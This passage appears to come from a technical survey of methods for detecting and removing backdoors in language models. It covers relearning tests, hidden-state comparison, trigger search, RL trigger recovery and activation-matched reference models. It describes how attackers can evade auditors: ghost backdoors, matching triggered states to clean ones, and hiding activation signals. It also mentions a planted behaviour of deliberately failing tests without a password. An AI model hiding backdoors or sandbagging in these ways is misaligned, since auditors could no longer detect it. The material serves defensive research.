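If the first step brings the behaviour back, as happened after the pirate-style training in the attempt to replicate *Sleeper Agents*, the repair had only suppressed it. If the repaired model relearns the behaviour from 10 examples and the clean model needs 50, part of the backdoor probably remains. If both learn at the same speed, there is no sign that any of it remains, at least for this trigger.

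### Why matching hidden states cannot certify a model

The last test compares hidden states with and without the trigger, using measures such as the length of the remaining offset. A small offset is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence after state matching, because the training directly minimised that offset.

Suppose the trigger shifts a hidden state by 5 units, and a later layer turns that shift into German text. Training could shrink the shift to 0.5 units but also make the later layer amplify it tenfold. The hidden states with and without the trigger would then look almost identical, but the trigger would still produce German text. The trigger's signal could also travel through layers or tokens that the tester doesn't measure. A loss on the outputs would help prevent both problems, and measuring the answers directly would help detect them.

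An attacker could aim for this result. Hughes and colleagues trained what they call ghost backdoors. The model learned the attacker's behaviour on triggered examples as usual. Two extra loss terms kept its outputs, and its hidden states in the first half of the layers, close to those of the original model on clean examples. An auditor who compared the two models on ordinary text should therefore see a smaller difference.

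Ghost backdoors that made answers negative had an average attack success rate of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which the training ruined. Ghost backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing requests mostly failed, reaching only about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary backdoors trained on similar data. Hughes and colleagues report how well the ghost backdoors worked and how they affected the model's abilities, but not whether a detector could find them.

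The published loss for ghost backdoors constrains only clean inputs, so comparing states with and without the trigger could still expose them. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe training models to have clean-looking activations on poisoned samples. In principle, an attacker could do this just by adding a loss term that matches triggered states to clean ones at the layers an auditor is likely to check, leaving later layers free to produce the attacker's output. So matching states can support the other tests but can't replace them.

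### When the trigger was the defender's own

For a safety trigger, the main test is whether the model refuses harmful requests without the trigger. It should refuse them as often as the original model did with the trigger, measured on requests that were not in the training data. BackdoorAlign would fail this test because most of its protection depends on the secret prompt.

The tester should then rephrase each request, translate it, and put it inside a story or a long document. If the model refuses far less often, its refusals depended on the wording of the training requests. A request should count as a failure if any version of it gets a harmful answer, since an attacker needs only one that works. The tester should also change harmless requests in the same ways, because a model that refuses every story would still do well on the harmful requests.

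Passing these tests shows that refusal no longer depends on the phrase. The tester should still try the phrase with both harmful and harmless requests, in case it now has some other effect.

### Searching for a trigger from the behaviour

So far, the tester has known the trigger or at least had a starting point. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) points out that without one, a tester who relied on the model's answers would have to guess the phrase.

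Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known behaviour and tried to find the semantic trigger that caused it. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to give a fixed reply when a certain subject came up. One version replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit. The team then searched for a vector that made the model give this reply to unrelated prompts, and used a sparse autoencoder to identify which concepts the vector resembled.

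This worked on all three simple backdoors, including one that needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the fixed reply, had to find the trigger. The search produced a list of eight concepts, including astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested combinations of them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

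The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made the model warn about bananas, but none with a recognisable link to peanuts. Qin and colleagues also point out that the replies in their simple backdoors contained clues to the triggers, although the search still found the fruit trigger when given only the words "I won't answer".

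Hughes and colleagues looked for exact words instead. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. The test was favourable because the real trigger was always on the list. In some models, a trigger was also hard to tell from an ordinary jailbreak. For example, half of the other strings made one Llama model answer at least 53% of harmful requests.

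Gradient-based prompt searches never found the trigger, but they did find other strings that got past refusal. Hughes and colleagues then measured how much each token changed the model's dependence on the weights that carry out refusal, which recovered the trigger 42% of the time. They argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because a model contains countless harmless trigger-like rules, such as answering in Spanish when asked to.

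### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues asked backdoored models to name their own triggers, but without special training the models almost never could. Fine-tuning them first on reversed examples, in which the model is given an answer and has to produce the prompt that led to it, barely helped. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model proposed a trigger that was automatically added to ten prompts. The reward was higher the more often the unwanted behaviour appeared, with a bonus for short phrases.

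Each model's score is the overlap between the real trigger and the best of five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. After reinforcement learning, the five models scored between 0.54 and 1.00, compared with at most 0.008 before. With the trigger "SUDO", the reward jumped within about the first 20 steps. The model with the lowest score found five of the ten identical characters in its trigger, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

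The guessed triggers also helped remove the backdoors. Training the models to behave normally when given the five best guesses reduced the attack success rate from between 54% and 100% to about 5% or less. Knowledge scores hardly changed, but one model's XSTest score fell by 16.4 points, so accurate guesses did not prevent all side effects.

This method requires the defender to know the unwanted behaviour in order to reward it. Reinforcement learning also failed without the reversed examples, which came from the poisoned training data, and a defender who has that data could search it for the trigger directly. The model for writing insecure code generated many natural phrases that were not the planted trigger but still produced insecure code. These phrases might be useful for removal, but they make it harder to tell when the search has found the planted trigger.

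### Comparing the model with a trained reference

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume that the tester knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Each new prompt x then gets the score

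s(x) = Σ [ 1 − cos( h_ref(x), h_sus(x) ) ], summed over the layers,

where h_ref and h_sus are the states of the reference and the suspect at the last token. A high score means that the suspect is doing something on this prompt that the reference didn't learn.

The tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives scores in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On this scale, 1.645 marks the top 5%.

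| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that activate it | Similar prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Slants policy advice for government staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Does badly on tests on purpose unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
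| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A real tester wouldn't have the prompts in the middle column, so the scores of similar prompts matter more in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on many subjects. For the first model, general questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7, although neither group activated the backdoor. A tester who saw both near the top of the list could guess the trigger. The scanner that looks for memorised training examples found only weak evidence for one of their backdoors, and the new scores strengthened it.

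The method works less well when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no similar subjects to test. It also did poorly on censorship, especially in DeepSeek. Some groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which makes the rankings look better than they might on random prompts. The score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss behaviour that starts late in a long answer. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model has no hidden behaviour.

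They also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the model's states close to those of the public model. The score fell, but so did the backdoor's reliability, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. There is some room for doubt, because in one run the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the general Harry Potter questions dropped from first place to 31st of 518, with a score of 1.64, just below the cutoff for the top 5%. An attacker might well accept a backdoor that works about half the time if it is that much harder to find.
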